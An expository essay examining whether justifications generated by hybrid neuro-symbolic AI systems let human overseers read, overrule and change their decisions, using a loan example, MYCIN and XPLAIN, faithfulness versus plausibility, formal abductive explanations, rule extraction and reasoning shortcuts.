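# Whether generated justifications make AI decisions governable by human overseers

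## The claim, the systems it concerns and the argument for it

Some AI systems give a reason with each decision, such as a chain of rules, a list of facts the system recognised in the case, or a paragraph of prose. Each of these is a justification, meaning a statement of facts and rules offered as grounds for a decision, whether or not they produced it. Many researchers believe that justifications let people govern the systems that give them. They believe this most firmly about hybrid systems, in which engineers write some of the knowledge as explicit rules and leave the rest to a trained neural network.

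The idea predates deep learning. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies that combine symbols with deep networks, cites MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s that could show a doctor which rules had led to a diagnosis. Such rule systems proved brittle on messy input. Neural networks handle it far better, but they store what they have learned in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Builders of hybrid systems want both readable rules and the ability to handle messy input, and 123 of the 273 studies describe designs in which symbols take part in the computation itself.

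Some recent proposals make the claim with few qualifications. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) requires, as a design criterion, that symbolic layers check the outputs of neural models, "ensuring explainability and epistemic control". *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes software for institutional decisions, such as whether a borrower in hardship qualifies for a modified loan, and presents auditability and human authority as properties of how the software runs. Whether such claims hold depends a good deal on the kind of hybrid system and on what "govern" means.

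### Three ways to join a network to rules

In an invented example, a bank's loan system uses a neural network to read an applicant's documents (payslips, an employer's letter, a credit file). The network outputs "stable job 0.9, prior default 0.2", and a rule then approves every applicant who has a stable job and no prior default. The two outputs are concepts, which are named intermediate facts that the neural part of the system passes to the symbolic part, here the rule.

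A simple rule engine rounds 0.9 for the job to a yes and 0.2 for the default to a no, and approves the loan. A probabilistic engine calculates with the unrounded numbers. If the two facts are independent, the chance that this applicant meets the rule is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, and the bank sets the threshold above which it lends. DeepProbLog, a logic programming language that takes a network's outputs as probabilities, works this way. With either engine, the rule is a line of text that the engine executes for each applicant, and an auditor who opens the system on the day of the decision will find it there.

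The bank could instead use the rule only during training. It would train one network to output all three answers (stable job, prior default, approve) and penalise it whenever the three break the rule. Stan and colleagues write the usual training objective as L(θ) + λL_sym(θ; C), where θ is the network's weights, L is its ordinary error on the task, C is the rules, and L_sym measures how badly the outputs violate them. The number λ sets how heavily violations are penalised. A large λ makes the network follow the rules more closely, but reduces accuracy where the rules are incomplete or wrong.

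The penalty and the rule are present only during training, so the bank deploys a network whose weights have been pushed towards the rule but which does not contain it. For a new applicant, the network can output 0.9 for stable job, 0.2 for prior default and a refusal, and nothing in the system will detect the contradiction. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. They class penalties of this sort as encouragement, because a penalty permits trade-offs and guarantees nothing about future inputs.

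In intermediate designs, engineers can compile rules into the network's layers, where the rules sometimes remain readable. They can also add a layer that gives zero probability to outputs that would violate a constraint, which *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) calls a shield layer. A shield operates at decision time, but it only blocks outputs and does not explain why the network produced one permitted output rather than another.

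In the remaining arrangement, a large language model calls a solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hybrid. In the first, symbolic software feeds, monitors and guards a neural model, which infers the answer. The paper adopts the second kind for public administration, in which the neural model translates and the symbolic software infers, so the citizen receives a plain-language description of a proof that the solver found. At the bank, the language model would turn the employer's letter into a formal statement that the applicant has a stable job, the solver would apply the lending rule, and the language model would write up the result.

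In this arrangement, an auditor can inspect explicit rules, provided that the bank wrote them and the solver used them. If the language model drafts new rules for each case, the auditor is inspecting the model's translation of the bank's policy, which may differ from the policy. The model may also choose which tool to call and how to interpret the answer, and Chiatti and colleagues describe both steps as often brittle.

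In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count tool calling as neuro-symbolic only if the model emits something like a query or a program that explicit operators then execute or check. They also include systems that use rules only in training, which is too broad for an overseer's purposes. The narrower definition that matters for governing requires explicit rules or logic to take part in the decision itself, which excludes the bank's penalty-trained network.

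### Traces, rationalisations and faithfulness

A trace is a record of the steps a system executed in reaching a decision. The loan engine's trace would read "stable job 0.9, prior default 0.2, lending rule applied, approved". The bank can give an applicant that trace as its justification, but many justifications are not traces. Suppose a single network goes straight from the documents to an approval, and a language model then writes a letter saying that the bank approved the loan because the applicant has steady employment and no record of default. Both may well be true, but the letter is still a rationalisation, a justification written to fit a decision reached in some other way.

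Rules that analysts extract from a network after training need the same caution, even though nobody wrote them to please a reader. They form a surrogate, a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate the network's outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that extracted rules often explain an approximation of the network's decision boundary, the line between approvals and refusals, rather than the computation the network used. A bank could use such rules to predict most of its network's decisions and still be wrong about why the network refused a given applicant.

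*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a prediction, so a justification is faithful to the degree that it identifies what produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. The approval letter above is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network in fact relied on the applicant's postcode. A printout reading "approved because the employer's letter carries a logo" might be perfectly faithful and still convince nobody. The worst case Jacovi and Goldberg describe is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

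Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to how a model decided, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its answer, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlighting reflects nothing about how the system decided. This makes it hard to establish faithfulness through user studies.

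Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is unlikely to be found, and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. The loan engine's trace shows why degrees are needed, since it records the rule and its two numerical inputs exactly but not how the network arrived at 0.9.

### Reading, overruling and changing a rule

An overseer is a person whose job is to check, correct or overrule a system's decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that overseers must understand the system's limits and likely errors and have the authority to reject or modify its recommendations, and that their employer must not punish them for disagreeing with it. The paper does not count merely pressing an approval button as oversight.

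A system's decisions are governable if an overseer can learn why a decision was made, judge it, and change both it and later decisions of its kind. This involves three activities: reading the grounds for a decision, overruling it, and changing the rule behind it. A loan officer might read in the trace that the system treated the applicant as having no prior default. If she then finds a default in the credit file and corrects the entry, and the system then refuses the loan, she has overruled one decision. She could also refuse the loan by hand, which would change the outcome but not the system's grounds. If the bank decides that a prior default should no longer bar loans under 1,000 euros and edits the rule, it changes the treatment of every later applicant in that position.

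A system can allow one of these and not the others. Chiatti and colleagues observe the same asymmetry across Google DeepMind's game-playing and theorem-proving systems. People can give AlphaGo new game rules or AlphaProof new lemmas, but AlphaGo cannot explain why a move is promising, and AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma.

A chatbot that explains itself at length gives overseers a lot to read but nothing they can edit. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) describes this as a problem of "persuasion vs. provenance" and argues that free-form explanations do not provide a decision state that anyone can audit and revise. It proposes storing each premise of a pending decision as a separate item with a status (draft, contested, committed or rejected), so that overseers can object to a specific premise. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* makes a similar criticism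 of explanation methods in general. With few exceptions, it argues, a user who discovers an undesired property through these methods can only retrain the model and hope for a better one.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the reasoning from justifications to governability needs five premises.

1. The justification names what produced the decision.
2. Its symbols mean to the system what they mean to the overseer.
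3. Correcting a named fact changes the decision accordingly.
4. Changing a named rule changes later decisions as intended.
5. Overseers notice bad justifications and can act on them.

If all five premises hold, an overseer who reads the justification learns the real grounds for the decision in words she understands, and can correct both that decision and future ones. If any premise fails, the full conclusion no longer follows, but part of it may still hold. For example, a bank's officers may still correct individual decisions well even if the bank's edits to its rules don't work as intended.

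The premises are separate. A trace can report exactly the value the engine used even if the network outputs "stable job" for any letter on company paper. When the answers are still correct, researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The justification then accurately reflects what the engine did but misleads the officer.

Whether an officer can correct a decision depends on how the system computes it. In the probabilistic loan engine, raising prior default from 0.2 to 1 gives 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the system refuses the loan. The penalty-trained network doesn't compute the approval from its other two outputs, so an officer who overwrites "prior default" changes that label but not the approval. Changing a rule in that network requires retraining it. Inspecting the software cannot establish the fifth premise, because that premise concerns loan officers, their workload and their standing in the bank.

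### Why researchers believe it

Marra and colleagues, who state the case most carefully, hold that neuro-symbolic models "can typically be regarded as interpretable by design", provided that the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. When a network passes named facts to explicit rules, those facts are a bottleneck that the decision has to pass through. A person can then trace which symbols led to the prediction and how, correct a wrong symbol, and perhaps fine-tune the network on the correction to keep it from repeating the mistake.

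The conditions considerably weaken the guarantee that "by design" seems to offer. Anyone can follow the loan rule, which has two clauses, but no overseer will get through an equally explicit proof with thousands of steps. The condition of shared meaning repeats the argument's second premise, so a designer who invokes it assumes what an overseer would want to see established. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but do not account for how the network produced its symbols.

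Yang (2026) goes further in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, calling for models that expose checkpoints while they compute. Each checkpoint must be meaningful to people without outside tools and "causally intervenable by construction", which means that later steps depend on its value, so changing it must change what follows. Yang gives the example of a system that handles a customer's refund request and is audited at the refund amount, where a mistake costs the company money.

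The argument for this design proceeds by elimination. Post hoc analysis tools examine a network only after it has produced its output. The step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer lets an overseer reject a bad output but not find the computation responsible for it. A single layer of concepts shows only one stage of a process that has many. Making the whole model readable would too severely limit the number of concepts it can store. A large model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions by packing them into nearly perpendicular directions, and a rule of one concept per direction would cut their number from exponential in the dimension to linear. The remaining option is to place several readable checkpoints in an otherwise opaque model.

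This is a good argument that correcting a fact can work, but it gives much less support to the idea that a checkpoint's value means what its label says. Yang requires each checkpoint to correspond to a human-readable concept, but an opaque network still supplies the value, and the definition does not ensure that the value matches the concept. The paper also concedes that most existing neuro-symbolic models have a small neural part and a narrow task, and that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's range. It cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write general knowledge down by hand, as a cautionary example.

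*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* makes the fullest case that people can change a system's rules. It proposes formal logic as a common language between people and networks. A user asks a trained network a question in logic, such as whether any two people from different groups with the same risk get the same outcome. If the answer is unwelcome, the user states the desired condition as a constraint, and further training distils it into the network. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. This gives people a precise way to say what they want changed, which ordinary explanation methods lack. But the revised rule ends up in the network's weights, so an auditor cannot look it up and has to test again how reliably the network follows it.

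Even people who favour these systems offer little support for the fifth premise. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, also want people and machines to share a language of symbols. Yet they cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experimental results, in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Stan and colleagues add that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation comprehensible, since much depends on its size, its layout and the names of its terms. They found that few studies in their corpus had shown such explanations to human subjects.

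## What a justification reports about the rules that were applied

The first premise, that a justification identifies what produced the decision, is most likely to hold when a system decides by explicit rules. An engine that applies written rules can store its proof, and software can turn that proof into readable sentences without adding anything.

### From a proof to a justification

To decide on an applicant, the bank's loan engine searches for a rule that concludes "approve" and finds the lending rule. It then checks the rule's two conditions against the network's rounded outputs. If both hold, the proof consists of the conclusion, the rule and the two facts. A template turns this proof into the sentence "The bank approved the loan because the applicant has a stable job and no prior default."

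MYCIN's explanations worked much like this. Its builders wanted them partly because they expected both experts and non-experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, *Methods for Generating Explanations*). *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey 1983) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to say whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program finds the rule that needs this fact and what the rule would conclude, then prints Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up the rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third brings up Rule 543, which treats corticosteroids in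 certain cases of bacterial meningitis as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

The doctor then answers no. After the consultation, a user can ask whether MYCIN considered steroids. The program displays that Rule 543 could have used that fact but its fourth clause was already false. It can also cite the rule that made the clause false.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares this method with "canned text", explanations that programmers write by hand and attach to parts of a program. Someone can change either the program or the text without updating the other. An explanation generated from the code and its trace can't become inconsistent with the code this way. The first premise therefore holds about as well as it could for the steps that the engine executed, but readers usually want to know more than which steps those were.

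### When an answer has several proofs

A probabilistic engine can reach one answer by several routes at once. In a standard toy problem for systems like DeepProbLog, a network classifies two images of handwritten digits and a rule adds the digits. Suppose the network assigns the first image a 0.6 probability of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 2, and splits the second evenly between 2 and 3. If the two readings are independent, there are four possibilities.

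| First image | Second image | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

The answer 5 has two proofs, and its probability is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A justification that includes only the stronger proof, "3 + 2 = 5", covers 0.3 of the 0.5, or 60% of the support for the answer. It contains no false statement about what the engine did, but leaves out the other 40%.

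This matters when someone tries to use the justification. Suppose a reader sees that the first image is plainly a 2, which refutes the printed proof. The probability of 5 is then the probability that the second image is a 3, which is 0.5. The probability of 5 was also 0.5 before, so refuting the proof has not changed the answer.

If the second image were slightly different and the network gave it 0.45 for a 2 and 0.55 for a 3, the most probable sum would still be 5, at 0.27 + 0.22 = 0.49. But the most probable single reading would be 3 and 3, at 0.33, which adds up to 6. Any single proof of the answer 5 would then depend on a reading that is less probable than one with a different sum.

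Percentages of support make sense for the digits because the two proofs exclude each other, but proofs in ordinary decisions often overlap. Suppose the bank adds a second rule that approves anyone with a guarantor, and the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to a valid guarantor, independently of the rest. The first rule alone gives the loan engine's earlier figure of 0.72. The probability that at least one rule applies is 1 − (0.28 × 0.5) = 0.86, which is less than 0.72 + 0.5 because both rules may apply to the same person. There is no uncontroversial way to divide the 0.86 between the job and the guarantor. A careful justification would list both routes, with the probability of each and of the two together.

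Listing every proof soon becomes impractical. If the images show two four-digit numbers, the answer 9,999 has 10,000 proofs, one for each value of the first number. The engine may never have assembled them. Marra and colleagues point out that computing such probabilities exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Compiling the rules into a circuit speeds up each later calculation, but the circuit can grow exponentially. Marra and colleagues also describe newer engines that explore possibilities only as needed and stop early with guaranteed bounds on the probability. In the table above, an engine that had examined only the two rows with a 3 in the first image could establish that the probability of 5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the threshold for accepting an answer were 0.25, it could stop there. Its trace would then contain a single proof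 and would be a complete record of what the engine did.

### Why the rule is there

A trace shows that a rule applied, but usually not why anyone wrote the rule. Clancey discovered how much this leaves out when he tried to teach medicine with GUIDON, a tutoring program he had built on MYCIN's rules. He had assumed that the rules would make sense to students because doctors had supplied them and they worked for diagnosis, and he was surprised by how little the explanations helped.

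His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN doesn't include this reason, since it needs only the patient's age and the drug's name to apply the rule. A doctor who has only the rule can't tell whether to break it in an unusual case, such as when no other drug will cure an infection, because that requires weighing the infection against stained teeth.

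Clancey found subtler gaps inside the rules. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule writers included the age clause because they assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to save the program a pointless question, though the clause looks like a medical criterion. The weights attached to conclusions can also be misread. Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a weight of 0.4. In causal rules like this one, the weights generally combine probability with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment, but a reader would naturally take them for strength of evidence. An overseer can therefore read every clause of the trace correctly and still misunderstand what the rule's author meant.

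The order of the questions has the same problem. The people who wrote the rules chose the order of clauses within each rule, often for good reasons that they did not record. The order of the rules themselves had no medical reason, since MYCIN tried them by number, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. MYCIN might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543.

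Asking the experts did not reliably fill these gaps. Clancey reports that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. He also describes how medical students were taught that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Research has since discredited this explanation, though it remains a good way to remember the rule. A persuasive reason for a rule may therefore be false even when the rule is sound.

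Swartout tried to record the reasons behind a program's code before they were lost. His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. The program could answer from its own code when they asked how it calculated a figure, but not when they asked why it was lowering a dose. The programmer had used the medical reasons to write the code but had not needed to include them for it to run. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

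His remedy, XPLAIN, has a second program write the first one and record how it did so. People supply a causal model and a set of general principles. The causal model includes the facts that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. One of the principles is to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a finding that causes a danger the drug also causes. Starting from the goal "administer digitalis", the writing program matches this principle against the causal model, finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit, and writes a check for each. It stores every step in a tree that runs from the general goal down to the finished code.

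The difference shows when a user asks why the program is requesting a laboratory value. When asked about calcium, the old advisor replies that its top goal is to begin therapy, that one step is to check sensitivities, and that it is now checking sensitivity due to calcium. When asked about potassium, XPLAIN replies that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so it will reduce the dose if potassium is low.

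The old advisor treated thyroid function and advanced age as factors that increase sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout and his colleagues later decided that these factors mainly slow the body's excretion of the drug and should not count as sensitivities. The old trace accurately showed the thyroid check, so an overseer could have found the mistake only by asking for the reason behind the check.

XPLAIN's justifications are faithful to the program's design, which is an unusual sense of the word. The causal facts they cite were used to write the program, but the program does not use them when it calculates a patient's dose. The quality of the justifications also depends on people having entered the right causes and principles, which XPLAIN cannot justify in turn. This limit is hard to avoid because, as Clancey observes, a causal explanation can always go one level deeper, and explaining the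 tetracycline rule soon leads into chemical bonding. Ten years later, he had lowered his own expectations. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls such reasons post-hoc design rationales, which do not prove a rule correct but help later readers interpret and improve it. Even this limited help covers a good part of what a bank needs when it reviews a lending rule whose author has left.

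### Explanations rebuilt for the reader

Complete traces are also hard to read. In the old digitalis advisor's explanation of how it had checked a patient's thyroid function, most of the steps were bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to one list and removing it from another. The medically important step, a reduction in the dose, appeared only as setting a factor to 0.67. XPLAIN marked the bookkeeping steps and left them out of explanations for doctors, which shortened the trace without inventing anything.

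Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that explanations which are little more than traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. In their view, an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They left the expert system unchanged and used a separate process to build a new chain from the data to the conclusion after the system had finished. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied the idea to plans for machining metal parts. When a user questions some aspect of a plan, their tool reconstructs lines of reasoning that might justify it, without relying on the planner's trace.

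By the definitions used so far, the product is a rationalisation, but its designers chose this openly and for a sensible purpose. A human consultant defending a diagnosis also gives the best case for it and seldom lists every idea she had.

Suppose the bank's loan engine contains an outdated rule that approves all employees of a former partner firm, and it approves an applicant under this rule. A reconstructive explainer searches the file and reports that the applicant has had the same job for nine years and has never missed a payment. The loan officer checks both facts, confirms them, and lets the approval stand. She is probably right about this loan, but she has learned nothing about the outdated rule, which will approve the next applicant from that firm, however bad the risk. A trace would have shown her the rule, but it would have been less useful for judging the applicant.

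A reconstructed explanation can help people judge an outcome while hiding the faults of the system that produced it. Overseers who have to correct the system also need the trace, and they need to know which of the two they are reading. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) helps distinguish them by listing nine types of explanation with a question for each. For a care provider, a trace-based explanation gives the steps the system took to reach a recommendation, while a scientific explanation gives the recommendation's biological basis. The paper recommends combining types to suit the user, which seems right, provided that a scientific explanation is never presented as a trace of the system's steps.

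### From the facts back to the pixels

The proof "3 + 2 = 5" starts from the network's reading of an image as a 3, but doesn't show what in the image led to that reading. Researchers in formal explanation approach this by asking which parts of the input were enough to guarantee the decision.

They call the answer an abductive explanation. Let a system κ give decision c for a case whose inputs have the values v. A set S of inputs is an abductive explanation if every possible case x that agrees with v on the inputs in S also receives c:

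∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) → κ(x) = c

and if removing any member of S would break this guarantee. When a prior default leads the loan engine to refuse an applicant, that single fact is an abductive explanation, because nothing about the applicant's job could have changed the refusal.

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a system that reads two handwritten binary numbers and decides whether the first is greater. The first is 000 and the second is 101, so the answer is no. To explain this answer, a solver assumes the opposite, that the first number is greater, and adds the six digits as facts, which contradict the assumption. The solver then searches for a smallest set of digits that still contradicts it, and finds a set of two, the leading 0 of the first number and the leading 1 of the second. With those fixed, the first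 number is at most 3 and the second is at least 4, whatever the other digits are.

This decision has five abductive explanations. Another is the set of all three zeros in the first number, which also suffices because zero is not greater than any digit. No digit can be dropped from that set either, although it has three digits and the other explanation has only two. An overseer who receives one explanation should not conclude that the remaining inputs were irrelevant, because they may appear in another explanation.

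A trace records which rules the engine applied and in what order. An abductive explanation omits this, but it holds for every case the system could have received, so it excludes facts that a trace can include even though they made no difference to the outcome. If the loan engine happened to check the applicant's job before refusing him for a default, the job would appear in the trace but not in the explanation.

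The extension to neuro-symbolic systems has two stages. The solver first explains the symbolic decision, as above, by identifying the facts that mattered. A second program then explains each of those facts by finding a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network's output for the corresponding image. It skips images that did not matter to the symbolic decision. Paul and colleagues prove that if both stages produce minimal sets and the images are independent of each other, the combined set of pixels is also minimal.

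They tested this on the binary numbers, on strings of digits that had to match a pattern, and on a puzzle based on Pac-Man. In the puzzle, a network classifies each cell of a 5 × 5 grid as empty, player, flag or ghost, and a logic program computes the length of the shortest path from player to flag that avoids the ghosts. A ghost belongs in the explanation only if the path might be shorter without it. On average, the first stage kept about 18% of the cells, or between four and five of the 25.

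The comparison below gives average results for the puzzle. SHAP is a widely used method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, but its estimates carry no guarantee. The purely neural system is a larger network that predicts the path length directly from the whole picture.

| Method | Share of pixels in the explanation | Time per explanation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, formal | 16.2% | 8 min 13 s | For every possible image |
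| Two stages, formal, nearby images only | 10.3% | 10 min 4 s | For images close to the original |
| Two stages, with SHAP for each cell | 17.3% | 1 s | None for the pixels |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid system | 4.6% | 20 h 46 min | None |
| SHAP on a purely neural system | 70.4% | 5 min 14 s | None |

Applying SHAP to the hybrid system as though it had no inner structure produced the shortest explanations, but Paul and colleagues considered them useless because they marked a few pixels in every cell, including cells that could not have affected the answer. The two-stage explanations were good because the logic program allowed the solver to discard most of the picture before any pixels were examined.

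The method is still far from handling a system that reads loan applications. The formal analysis ran on tiny networks, with two hidden layers of ten units each for the digits and one layer of 128 for the puzzle. Even so, explaining a comparison of two three-digit binary numbers took about two minutes on a laptop. The purely neural systems used for comparison had layers of up to 7,500 units, which made them too large for the formal tool to handle in a reasonable time. Current language models are many orders of magnitude larger.

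Another obstacle is that the facts may not rest on separate inputs. The grid cells are separate images, but the bank's network may use the same payslip to judge both the applicant's job and his debts. The pixels collected for each fact would together still guarantee the decision, but some might be unnecessary. The definition also assumes that the network passes on a single value for each image, which suits an engine that rounds but not a probabilistic one. If the two digits are read as 3 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.55, the explanation would be for the sum 6, but the probabilistic engine's answer is 5.

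An overseer learns rather little about the network even from a perfect result. It identifies pixels that are enough for the network to answer "ghost", but not why the network connects them with ghosts. Many minimal sets exist, and the one she sees depends on the order in which the program tries to discard pixels. If it starts at the top left, the explanation consists mostly of pixels near the bottom. Paul and colleagues start with dark pixels and those near the edges, because people expect the bright shapes in the middle to matter, and they report that the resulting explanations look better. These explanations are no less true, since every minimal set carries the same guarantee. But they resemble human perception partly because of the search order, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the network relies on the same features people do.

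### Rules extracted from a trained network

The methods described so far start with a system that contains explicit rules. Rule extraction instead starts with a trained network that has none and produces a rule-based surrogate for the network.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes how one such method, NeSyFOLD, extracts rules from a network that classifies photographs of rooms. Analysts run all the training images through the network and record how strongly each filter in its last convolutional layer responds. A filter is a small pattern detector the network has learned. They convert each response to 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold for that filter. A rule-learning program then looks for short rules, with exceptions, that predict the class from these ones and zeros. At first, a rule might be that an image shows a kitchen if filter 54 is active and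 filter 3 is not. To make the rules readable, another program takes the images that activate a filter most strongly and checks which labelled objects overlap with the active region. After this step, a rule might be that a room is a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow and no sink.

A related method, NeSyViT, extracts rules from vision transformers, which spread information across the whole network and have no convenient filters. It replaces the network's final layer with one whose units are trained towards 0 or 1. One of the resulting rules classifies an image as a bathroom if the network detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This rule may distinguish bathrooms from kitchens very well, but it is an absurd reason to believe that a room is a bathroom, because most places contain none of those three things.

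Researchers usually judge extracted rules by fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer. Rules with high fidelity can still be unfaithful to how the network decides. Suppose the bank's network decides entirely by postcode and refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants. Of those 200, 180 have unstable jobs, while 780 of the 800 it approves have stable ones. An analyst who has the job data but not the postcodes extracts the rule "refuse if the job is unstable". This rule agrees with the network on 180 + 780 = 960 applicants, a fidelity of 96%.

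In all 1,000 cases, the rule is wrong about how the network decided. It gives a plausible but false reason for 180 of the refusals and none for the other 20, a tenth of the total, even though it agrees with 96% of the network's decisions. Those 20 applicants have stable jobs and are the most likely to complain. If the bank then opened in a city where jobs and postcodes were unrelated, but a fifth of applicants still lived in refused postcodes and a fifth had unstable jobs, agreement would drop to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%.

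Researchers face the same difficulty when they replace one layer of a language model with a transcoder, a more readable network trained to reproduce the layer's outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports a warning by the researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict those outputs accurately by a different mechanism, and may then fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is to match derivatives as well as outputs, so that the transcoder responds to small changes in the input as the original layer does. To pass such a test, a surrogate for the bank's network would have to react to postcodes and ignore jobs. This is a much better test than agreement on past cases, but it covers only small changes around the cases someone has tried.

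The bank can instead let the extracted rules make the decisions. NeSyFOLD supports this because its rules run as a program on top of the network's filters and can produce a proof for each classification. The proof then traces how the system in use reached its decision. The 4% of cases where the rules and the old network disagree become different answers for applicants rather than errors in the explanation. However, the rules still get their facts from the filters, and a program named those facts by measuring overlap in pictures.

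## Whether the symbols mean what the overseer reads

Even a faithful trace misleads its reader if one of its words corresponds to something in the network other than what the reader takes it to mean. When the bank's loan engine refuses an applicant because "stable job" is false, the overseer can infer that the applicant lacks a stable job only if the network has learned to detect job stability under that label.

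A symbol's name doesn't establish that it means what the overseer reads. Engineers usually train hybrid systems on final answers alone, because paying people to label every intermediate fact is expensive. The bank would collect thousands of old files with the correct decision for each, then adjust the network's weights until the lending rule, applied to the network's outputs, reproduced those decisions. No label would indicate whether an applicant has a stable job, so any way of filling in the two facts that leads to the correct decisions would fit the training data equally well.

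Suppose the network learns never to report a default, and to report a stable job only for applicants who have one and have never defaulted. The rule then approves exactly the right people, but the network has learned a reasoning shortcut. When a woman with nine years in the same job and one old default applies, the bank correctly refuses her but gives the false reason that she doesn't have a stable job.

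### Counting the readings that fit

Let g stand for the true facts of a case and β for the rules, which turn facts into an answer. Let α stand for the network's reading, which turns the true facts into the facts it reports. The correct answer is β(g), and the system's answer is β(α(g)). Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the problem, define a reasoning shortcut as a reading α that gets at least one combination of facts wrong but satisfies

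β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts in a task is the number of readings that satisfy this equation, minus one for the correct reading.

A small example shows how the count works. A system receives two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and must output their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The training data include all four combinations. The system applies one network, the reader, to each image separately, so there are only four ways to read the two symbols. The table also shows the results when the label is "and" instead, which is 1 only when both bits are 1.

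| How the reader takes the symbols | Fits exclusive-or? | Fits "and"? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, 1 as 1 (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| 0 as 1, 1 as 0 (swapped) | Yes | No, it gives 1 for two 0s |
| Both as 0 | No, the bits never differ | No, it gives 0 for two 1s |
| Both as 1 | No, the bits never differ | No, it gives 1 for two 0s |

Two of the four readings fit exclusive-or, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. The swapped reading fits because flipping both bits never changes whether they differ. More examples would not rule it out, since the training data already cover every combination.

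A network that processes both images together has far more possible mappings. It can read each of the four combinations as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 mappings. It gets every label right if it reads 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10. That leaves two options for each combination, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings get every label right. One of these reads every combination correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut reads 00 as 11 and everything else correctly.

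If the reader takes each image separately, only the correct reading fits under "and". Marconato and colleagues describe the general condition behind this, which Wang and colleagues introduced. When all the images show the same symbol, each symbol must give a different answer. A reader that mistakes symbol g for symbol c then gives the wrong answer for a pair of g's, so a single training example with two g's exposes the mistake. Addition meets the condition, because two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8, but exclusive-or does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

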